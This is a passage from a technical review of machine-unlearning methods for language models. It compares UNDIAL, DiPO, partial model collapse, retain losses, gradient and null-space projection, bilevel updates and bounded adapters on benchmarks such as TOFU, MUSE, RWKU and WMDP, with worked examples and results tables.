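All three methods that train on false answers also made the model much less truthful on unrelated questions. Ye and colleagues call this *hallucination spillover* and compare it to the spread of refusals, since a model trained to make things up about a few people starts to do so elsewhere. They suspect that the refusal-trained model scored high on HaluEval because refusals avoid false statements, not because the model became more honest.

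They attribute part of the loss of retained knowledge to contradictions in the training data. A program that generates false passages one at a time may write that the novelist Stephen King was born in Beijing in one passage and in Tokyo in another, so the gradients partly cancel. Gradients pointed in opposing directions for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person, compared with nearly half of pairs of unconstrained false passages.

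To remove the contradictions, Ye and colleagues had a language model write one consistent false profile for each person. They then generated 500 passages from each profile and discarded any that didn't match it, which eliminated the gradient conflicts. Ordinary training on these passages reduced accuracy on forgotten facts to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% for the contradictory passages. Accuracy on retained facts was nearly the same, at 56.6% with the consistent passages and 57.2% with the contradictory ones. Reducing the share of contradictory passages to 10% did not improve forgetting over the fully contradictory set.

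Consistency therefore improved forgetting but did not protect retained knowledge. The retain cost, calculated using the original accuracies in the table, fell from about 0.80 to 0.65, which is still about twice NPO's. The consistent passages also repeat one short list of facts about each person, which might be another reason their gradients agree more.

This result seems to conflict with AltPO's, where five invented answers to the same question worked better than one, even though they usually contradicted one another. However, AltPO explicitly suppresses the true answer and uses the invented answers to spread the model's probability, whereas training on false passages relies on a new fact displacing the old one, which works better if the new fact is always the same. Ye and colleagues' mixing experiment used only ordinary training on passages, so it doesn't show whether consistent answers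 would improve AltPO.

### Adjusting the model's own predictions

A developer can avoid writing replacement answers by building the target from the probabilities the model already gives. *UNDIAL*, which Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, introduced, takes the original model's logits at each position in a forget-set text, subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, and converts the result into probabilities, p_adj. It then minimises

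− sum over positions and tokens v of p_adj(v) × log p_θ(v)

where p_θ is the current model's distribution. This loss is lowest when the model matches the adjusted distribution, so unlike NPO it has a definite place to stop.

The third column of the four-answer table is an example of such a target, with γ at about 5. It avoids squeezing because the other answers keep their original proportions, but the most likely answer is still "the Kuwaiti capital". UNDIAL steers the model towards its second most likely answer, and whether that answer is safe depends on the probabilities the model already assigns.

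Dong and colleagues first tested UNDIAL on passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised. Extraction likelihood measures how much of the memorised text the model reproduces, and MAUVE measures the quality of its ordinary writing.

| Model | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| NPO, weaker setting | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| NPO, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 |
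| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |

The two methods were equally good at halving memorisation. When Dong and colleagues pushed further, NPO's writing collapsed, while UNDIAL's declined but remained usable.

In longer runs on the MUSE news articles, NPO's distance from the target model barely changed at first, then improved briefly before the model collapsed. A developer would have had to stop training during that short interval. UNDIAL settled at a stable distance for every learning rate and value of γ tested, although larger values did more damage to retained text.

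UNDIAL also preserved utility better in MUSE's tests of larger forget sets and successive unlearning requests, where NPO loses much of its utility. Over four requests, UNDIAL kept its utility score above 0.4, while all the gradient-ascent and NPO baselines, including those with retain terms, fell close to zero. Dong and colleagues took the baseline scores for both tests from the original MUSE paper and trained UNDIAL with small low-rank adapters, which limit how much training can change a model. Some of UNDIAL's stability may therefore come from the adapters.

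*Distribution preference optimisation* (DiPO) suppresses several likely tokens at once. At each position, Qin and colleagues select the highest logits, for example the top 5%, and build two distributions from them. Adding α times each selected logit to itself gives a memory-enhancing distribution, and subtracting the same amount gives a forgetting one. On the forget set, the forgetting distribution is the preferred one, π_w, and the memory-enhancing one is the rejected one, π_l. On the retain set, the roles are reversed. The loss is

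−log σ(β[D(π_l, π_θ) − D(π_w, π_θ)] − β[D(π_l, π_ref) − D(π_w, π_ref)])

where D is the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second, summed over positions. The loss falls as the model moves towards π_w and away from π_l.

In the four-answer example, if the logits are 4.50, 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the top two are selected, and α is 1, the forgetting distribution gives "Cairo" 50% and each of the other answers about 17%. DiPO therefore suppresses the paraphrase too, which UNDIAL does not, but it also makes nonsense more likely.

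A technical weakness of the construction is that the target depends partly on an arbitrary feature of the logits. Adding 2 to all four logits would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but the forgetting distribution would then give "Cairo" 70% and the first two answers 3% each.

On TOFU's 10% task, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86, compared with 0.45 for NPO with a retain loss, at similar utility. This gain depends on using the new loss on both the forget and retain sets. When Qin and colleagues replaced DiPO's retain term with an ordinary retain loss, forget quality fell to 0.00003.

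On the MUSE news articles, DiPO kept almost all the retained facts, scoring 51.5 against 40.5 for NPO with a retain loss. But it forgot little of the articles' content, scoring 53.2 compared with 33.1 for the retrained model. One of the paper's examples of success is also doubtful. When asked about the author who writes in English, the DiPO model replied that her earlier works were in English and her newest ones in Chinese, which still reveals the fact.

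### Training on the model's own answers

*Partial Model Collapse* (PMC) turns a known hazard into a method. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose information, and Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, cause this loss only on forget-set questions. For each question, the current model generates n answers. A reward function scores them, and the model trains on the best one:

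L_PMC = λ × retain loss + average over forget questions of −log π_θ(selected answer | question)

No gradient comes from the true answer. If the original model gives that answer 90% of the time, five samples have a 41% chance of including at least one other answer. Training on that other answer makes it more likely in the next round, so the process accelerates. Scholten and colleagues prove that the reward converges to its maximum, assuming no sampling error and a model that can fit any distribution exactly.

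The PMC experiments covered 100 configurations of each method on TOFU's 10% task, with five random seeds per configuration. PMC had a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than NPO, SimNPO and training on "I don't know". With PMC, the smaller model, Phi-1.5, often converged on phrases such as "The answer is not available", and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to refuse only questions about the forgotten authors. PMC can therefore produce refusals that no developer wrote.

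The same paper describes two side effects of lowering the true answer's probability directly. On unrelated Wikipedia text, NPO reduced the probability of tokens that also occur in the forget set by 0.12 on average, and some probabilities fell from nearly 1 to 0. Under PMC, the average change was about zero. Scholten and colleagues also turned 84 forget-set questions into multiple-choice ones. Under NPO, the correct option was often the least likely, especially when the lowest probability was very small, so an attacker could recover the fact by choosing the least likely option. PMC showed no such pattern.

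PMC is slow because it generates answers throughout training. Sampling more answers generally improved forgetting but takes longer. PMC also doesn't avoid the private text entirely, because the developer needs the true answer to calculate the reward, which is 1 minus the ROUGE overlap between a sampled answer and the true one.

This reward also measures wording rather than meaning. In the four-answer example, "the Kuwaiti capital", "Cairo" and "Running running" share no words with "Kuwait City", so all three would receive the maximum reward. PMC breaks ties by taking the answer it sampled first, which would usually be the paraphrase. The tests of forgetting also used ROUGE, so they could miss an answer leaked in different words. Scholten and colleagues suggest scoring samples against a list of acceptable answers, or with a model that never trained on the private data. Either method would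 remove the need for the true answer, and a well-chosen list would also exclude the paraphrase.

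## Protecting retained knowledge during training

Updates from a forget loss also change parameters that retained answers depend on, whether the loss suppresses an answer or replaces it. Some methods therefore leave the forget loss largely as it is and restrict what else can change. The simplest add a penalty for damage to retained answers. Others alter the direction of each update or cap the size of the weights.

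### The retain loss and the KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO with each of two added terms:

retain loss = average over the retain set of −log π_θ(y|x)

KL penalty = average over the retain set of KL(π_θ(·|x) from π_ref(·|x))

The retain loss depends only on the probability of the recorded answer y. The KL penalty compares the current model's whole distribution over answers with the reference model's and grows with any difference between them.

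Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a retained question a probability of 60%, and two wrong answers 30% and 10%.

| Probabilities after unlearning | Retain loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (unchanged) | 0.51 | 0 |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 90%, 7.5%, 2.5% | 0.11 | 0.23 |

In the second row, the two wrong answers have swapped places, which leaves the retain loss unchanged. In the third row, the model has become better at the question, but the KL penalty still increases.

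The KL penalty has no gradient at the first step, when the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so it takes effect only after the model has changed. It has the practical advantage of needing only questions, because the reference model supplies the target. But the reference model was trained on the forget set, so the penalty also preserves any influence the forget set had on retained answers. The retain loss avoids this problem because it is the same loss used to produce the retrained model.

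In the results described earlier, NPO did better with the retain loss on TOFU's 10% task but with the KL penalty on MUSE's Harry Potter task, so neither term is better on every task.

### How much weight to give the retain loss

On TOFU's 10% task, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss in NPO from 0 to 5. Model utility rose throughout. To their surprise, forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, but it fell above 2.

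They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, which would explain the rise in forget quality. A model that has lost its grammar no longer answers like a retrained one, so its forget quality can be low even if it reveals nothing. They suggest that forget quality falls when the retain weight exceeds 2 because the NPO term becomes too small. AdamW rescales its steps, so only the ratio of the two terms matters, and the NPO term's share of the total weight drops from a third at 2 to a sixth at 5.

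The conjecture is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure sentence patterns and facts separately. Adding a retain loss also does not always raise forget quality. In Zhou and colleagues' runs on the 5% task, it lowered NPO's forget quality from 0.96 to 0.22. Zhang and colleagues found that the retain loss mattered more for larger forget sets, which may explain part of the difference. These results do not support recommending a weight of 2 in general.

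### Choosing neighbouring facts

Collateral damage is usually worst close to the forget set, so a developer might fill the retain set with facts close to the forgotten one. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, find such facts with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as "Einstein – won – Nobel Prize". Their method, Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS), collects facts near the forgotten one in the graph and keeps the ten most similar in meaning. It then adds them to NPO:

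L_NEDS = L_NPO + λ × sum over neighbours n of wₙ × (−log π_θ(yₙ|xₙ))

where xₙ and yₙ are a question and answer about neighbour n, and wₙ is its weight. Dahal and colleagues derive this from a constraint that a neighbour's probability should not change in either direction. The loss itself is an ordinary retain loss on the neighbours, so it penalises only a fall.

Their benchmark, also called GONE, takes facts from Wikidata and a database of commonsense knowledge. It tests each forgotten fact with a direct question, with the relation reversed, and with chains of two or three facts. The forgetting scores are 1 minus the ROUGE overlap with the true answer. *Locality* is the ROUGE overlap on other facts about the same subject, chosen so that their answers are more than three links from the forgotten answer. These are the Wikidata results in question-and-answer format, where higher is better.

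| Model | Method | Direct | Reversed | Chains | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | NPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | NEDS | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

On Mistral, NPO and NEDS achieve about the same forgetting except on reversed questions, and NEDS has better locality. But the learning rate chosen for NEDS was a fifth of NPO's, which could explain some of the difference. On Llama, NEDS forgets far more and NPO has much better locality, so neither is clearly better. NPO's locality on Llama is also well above the original model's, although NPO never trains on retained answers. Training may have changed the form of the answers, which also affects ROUGE scores.

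The forgetting on Llama is also less complete than a score of 1.00 suggests. After NEDS, the model still gave the tokens of the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.79, down from 0.94. NPO left it at 0.88.

It is doubtful whether the neighbours need to be close. Dahal and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the neighbours with random entities at least six links away, and locality stayed between 0.88 and 0.91. They present this as robustness to poor neighbour selection, but it also suggests that almost any retained facts would have worked as well. But locality may be the wrong test, because it excludes the facts closest to the forgotten answer, which are the ones the neighbours should protect most.

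RWKU, the benchmark of facts about real people, does test nearby knowledge. On RWKU, Dahal and colleagues drew the retain set from tests of general ability instead of from neighbouring facts. NEDS reduced accuracy on forgotten facts from 79.6% to 50.9%, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell even further, from 90.7% to 57.7%. In the benchmark's original results, NPO scored 69.7% on forgotten facts and 86.7% on neighbouring ones. NEDS kept its general scores, so the retain set protected general abilities but not knowledge related to the forgotten person.

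### When neighbours or retain data are missing

Most deletion requests don't come with a knowledge graph. In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026) ask a language model to name concepts close to the forbidden subject but outside it. For Harry Potter, one might be *Fantastic Beasts*. They turn these concepts into questions and answers, and sample Wikipedia for general knowledge.

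Zhong and colleagues also found that data format affects how well the training gradients align. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradients for forgetting, for keeping neighbours and for resisting attacks had cosine similarities of only 0.04 to 0.08 when some data were book passages and others were questions. Converting all the data to question-and-answer form aligned the gradients strongly. A retain set in one format may therefore do little to protect the same knowledge in another. They trained with a distillation loss, so they did not test the generated neighbours with NPO.

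The language model that generates neighbours can include a concept that belongs to the forget set, and training on the retain loss will then restore it. It can also write false answers, which the unlearned model will be trained to reproduce. A KL penalty avoids this second problem because it needs only the questions.

Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well for isolated private facts, but argue that even obscure people usually have an employer and a home town that can serve as neighbours. The developer may not have those facts, though, and collecting them about someone who has asked for deletion would be awkward.

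Without retain data, a developer can instead protect the harmless words in the forget set, as Zhou and colleagues' preservation loss does. This worked well on TOFU but didn't preserve any retained facts on MUSE.

### Projecting the forget update

A retain loss adds its gradient to the forget gradient, and the sum may still point in a harmful direction. *Gradient projection* removes the harmful part directly. If g_f and g_r are the gradients of the cross-entropy loss on the forget and retain sets, as before, the projected ascent step follows

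ḡ_f = g_f − [(g_f·g_r) / (g_r·g_r)] g_r

In the earlier example, g_f was (2, 1), g_r was (1, 1) and the step size was 0.01. Plain ascent raised the forget loss by 0.05 and the retain loss by 0.03. Here g_f·g_r is 3 and g_r·g_r is 2, so

ḡ_f = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The dot product of ḡ_f and g_r is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a small step leaves the retain loss unchanged. The forget loss rises by 0.01 × (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.005, a tenth of the rise without projection.

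In general, the share of the forgetting that survives is the squared sine of the angle between the two gradients.

| Angle between gradients | Forgetting that survives |
|---|---|
| 90° | 100% |
| 60° | 75% |
| 30° | 25% |
| 10° | 3% |
| 0° | 0% |

When the gradients nearly coincide, almost everything that would make the model forget would also damage retained answers, so projection removes it. A larger step size only partly helps. Getting back to 0.05 in the example requires a step size ten times larger, which makes the projected step about three times as long as the original one. The calculation ignores the curvature of the retain loss, whose effect grows with the square of the step's length. If the curvature is similar in both directions, this ignored effect becomes about ten times as large.

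All of this applies to NPO too, since on a single example it steps in the same direction as gradient ascent.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, note that this form of projection is inefficient when the gradients overlap and can still cause collapse if the step size is badly chosen. Their update instead lowers the retain loss, but only in directions that leave the forget loss unchanged. In the example, it follows −g_r with its component along g_f removed, which is (0.2, −0.4). The model therefore forgets only indirectly, as further training on retained data displaces the rest.

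Their main method, UNO, adds a term to the loss that pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. They tested it on image generators, but did not test it on language models or with NPO. After unlearning a class of face photographs, the generator relearned that class faster than a generator trained only on the retained photographs could learn it, so it had not lost the information completely.

### Deciding which loss has priority

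Projection gives the retain set priority, because forgetting gets only what is left over. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues take the opposite position in *BLUR* (a training method, not the benchmark of the same name). They argue that when the law requires deletion, incomplete forgetting is unacceptable, so the retain loss should come second. They write this as a *bilevel* problem, with one optimisation inside another:

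minimise the retain loss over all models that minimise the forget loss

Each update takes a full step on the forget loss and adds only the part of the retain step that is orthogonal to the forget step.

They use a toy problem to argue that a weighted sum of the two losses cannot achieve the same result. The problem has one parameter θ, a forget loss of |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| and a retain loss of (θ − 2)². The forget loss is lowest for every θ from −1 to 1, and within that range the retain loss is lowest at θ = 1. But the example is weaker than they suggest, because minimising a weighted sum also gives θ = 1 whenever the weight on the forget loss is at least 1.

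Their measurements on NPO are better evidence. They trained Llama-2-7B on the MUSE news articles using NPO with a retain loss. The gradients of the two losses conflicted at most steps, and the combined update kept switching which loss it favoured. With the bilevel update, NPO beat the best baseline by 19% on forgetting and 11.7% on utility. The method also works with other forget losses. With RMU's loss, it forgot 16.6% better than RMU at the same utility.

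NPO is a poor fit for the bilevel formulation because its loss has no minimum. Giving that loss strict priority therefore lowers the answer's probability well below what it would be under a retrained model.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, again prioritise the retain set. Before every forgetting step, their method takes several training steps on retained data to repair earlier damage. The forgetting step includes a penalty that rises quickly whenever the retain loss exceeds a limit and falls slowly afterwards. They argue that the opposite order would allow several destructive steps in a row with nothing to counteract them. That objection applies to methods that run a full inner loop of forgetting, but BLUR combines forgetting and retention in each update.

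BLADE replaces NPO with a loss that increases the model's uncertainty about each forgotten token until it is high enough. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, BLADE had a combined score for forgetting and retention of 0.82, and BLUR with NPO scored 0.74. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle which order is better. Excessive forgetting also raises the combined score. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on every task, while the retrained model scored only 0.66 on the 1% task.

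### Setting a quota for forgetting

Chen and colleagues turn their search for a less damaging step, described earlier, into a training method called hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU). Each step must raise the forget loss by at least Q, which the developer chooses, and can be no longer than R. If training on the retain set alone would meet the quota, the method does only that. Otherwise the best step is

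Δ = (Q/|g_f|²) g_f − √(R² − Q²/|g_f|²) × u

where u is a vector of length 1 along the part of g_r at right angles to g_f. The first term supplies exactly the required forgetting, and the second uses the remaining length to protect the retain set.

In the running example, let R be 0.0224, the length of the plain ascent step, and Q be 0.025, half of what that step achieves. The first term is then (0.010, 0.005), and the second adds (0.0087, −0.0173). The table compares this step with the others.

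| Update | Step | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | (0.020, 0.010) | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| GradDiff, equal weights | (0.010, 0) | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Projection | (0.005, −0.005) | 0.005 | 0 |
| BLUR | (0.022, 0.006) | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| HAMU | (0.0187, −0.0123) | 0.025 | 0.006 |

BLUR keeps all the forgetting but prevents almost none of the damage to retained knowledge. HAMU raises the forget loss by 0.025, the same as a half-length gradient-ascent step would, but raises the retain loss by far less than that step's 0.015. Some damage is unavoidable here because the gradients are only about 18 degrees apart, below the 30-degree limit for this quota. HAMU can detect this before taking the step and stop.

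Chen and colleagues also offer a version that maximises forgetting while guaranteeing that the retain loss improves. When three quarters of a CIFAR-10 forget set was a random mixture of classes, only their two versions made noticeable progress on one loss without harming the other. When the whole forget set was random, the version that requires a set amount of forgetting also damaged retained performance.

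On a version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, HAMU and GradDiff were the only methods in the main comparison that raised the forget loss while lowering the retain loss, and HAMU changed both losses more. The version of HAMU designed to guarantee retention slightly violated that guarantee because the steps were too long for the approximation, and a lower learning rate fixed this. HAMU's formulation allows the NPO loss, but the main experiments used ordinary cross-entropy. The quota covers only how far the forget loss rises, so a developer can't use it to determine when the model matches a retrained one.

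### Null-space projection

An update projected away from the average retain gradient can still harm some retained examples, because gains on others can offset that harm in the average. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, instead protect the model's internal representations of individual tokens. They insert a matrix U after the feedforward part of several middle layers, where it multiplies each token's representation h. U starts as the identity matrix, so it initially leaves h unchanged.

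Let H_R be a table with one column for each retained token's representation. If a change ΔU satisfies

ΔU H_R = 0

then the layer's output stays the same for every one of those tokens, however large ΔU is. Such changes act only on the *null space*, the directions in which the retained representations have no component. Real representations usually have some component in every direction, so Wang and colleagues also accept directions in which it is very small. A threshold γ decides how small.

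Suppose every retained representation is a multiple of (1, 0), and the forgotten one is (1, 0.1). The update can act only on the second coordinate, which is 0.1 for the forgotten representation, so changing the layer's output by 1 takes a weight change of 10. If the forgotten representation were (1, 0), no permitted update could change the output for it, as Wang and colleagues point out. Null-space projection therefore has the same limit as gradient projection, except that the overlap is between representations rather than gradients.

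For each forgotten token, they find a representation that would make the original answer more likely, then solve directly for the permitted update that moves the token towards the opposite of that representation. They don't use NPO. This table gives their results on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, forgotten | ROUGE, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
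| Original | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Null-space method | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

The null-space method preserves much more knowledge about the retained authors than the NPO baseline does, and it suppresses the forgotten answers further. But both methods fail the forget quality test by a wide margin, and the baseline is far weaker than other groups' NPO runs, which scored 0.79 on the same task.

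On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, the method reduced accuracy on biology questions from 64% to 37% and accuracy on MMLU from 61% to 49%. NPO reduced biology accuracy to 48% and MMLU accuracy to 44%. The method's 12-point loss of general knowledge is still large, given that its biology accuracy remained well above chance.

In tests on the smaller Phi-1.5 model, removing the projection substantially reduced utility and ROUGE on retained authors, and also reduced forget quality. Raising γ tenfold damaged retained answers without improving forgetting. As Wang and colleagues reduced the amount of general text used to build H_R, utility held up at first and then declined, because the method cannot protect directions that its sample of retained text misses.

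Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar projection to the forget gradient in *KUDA*, but loosen it because a strict version would block too much forgetting when the knowledge to be removed is entangled with the knowledge to be kept. Their forget loss pushes internal representations away from their original positions, so this isn't a test of NPO either. They report almost complete removal of the target knowledge, with utility losses of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP.

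### Bounded adapters

Garg and colleagues, who traced the instability of gradient ascent to growing weights, limit the size of the weights instead of the direction of the update. LoRA adds the product of two small trainable matrices, ABᵀ, to each frozen weight matrix W₀, and nothing stops that product from growing. They pass each of its entries through a bounded function φ:

W = W₀ + φ(ABᵀ)

With φ = tanh, an entry of 50 in ABᵀ adds only about 1 to the weight. Another function tested, φ = sin(ω × entry), stays between −1 and 1 for any frequency ω. The method needs adapters, because applying φ to the original weights would overwrite what the model had learned.

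The sine version was tested with GradDiff rather than NPO. On TOFU's 10% task with Phi-1.5, it kept gradient norms between 10 and 100, avoiding the explosion seen earlier with ordinary LoRA.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff with LoRA | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| GradDiff with tanh | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| GradDiff with sine | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
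| NPO, all weights trained | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Maximum entropy with LoRA | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The bounded method does much better than ordinary LoRA, which uses the same forget and retain losses and differs only in having no bound. Its advantage over the best existing method is small. The method in the last row of the table, which trains the model to be uncertain about forgotten answers, does almost as well without a bound. Garg and colleagues nevertheless claim a gain of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest baseline, even though the table is their own.

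Another test of the method used passages that GPT-Neo-1.3B had memorised. The sine version reduced the extraction score from 67.6 to 0.3, and perplexity on ordinary text fell slightly, from 11.5 to 10.9. GradDiff with ordinary LoRA reduced the extraction score to 1.7, but perplexity rose to 31.8.

On the MUSE news articles with Llama-2-7B, the sine version scored 42.1 on retained facts, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. It scored 5.2 on forgotten facts, far below the retrained model's 33.1, so it forgot too much. The bound keeps the weights from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't specify which knowledge to keep, and a change of 1 is large compared with most weights in a language model. In these experiments, protecting particular facts still depended on GradDiff's retain loss. NPO's adaptive weight already slows the growth that the bound prevents, and Garg and colleagues did not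 test whether adding the bound would improve NPO.
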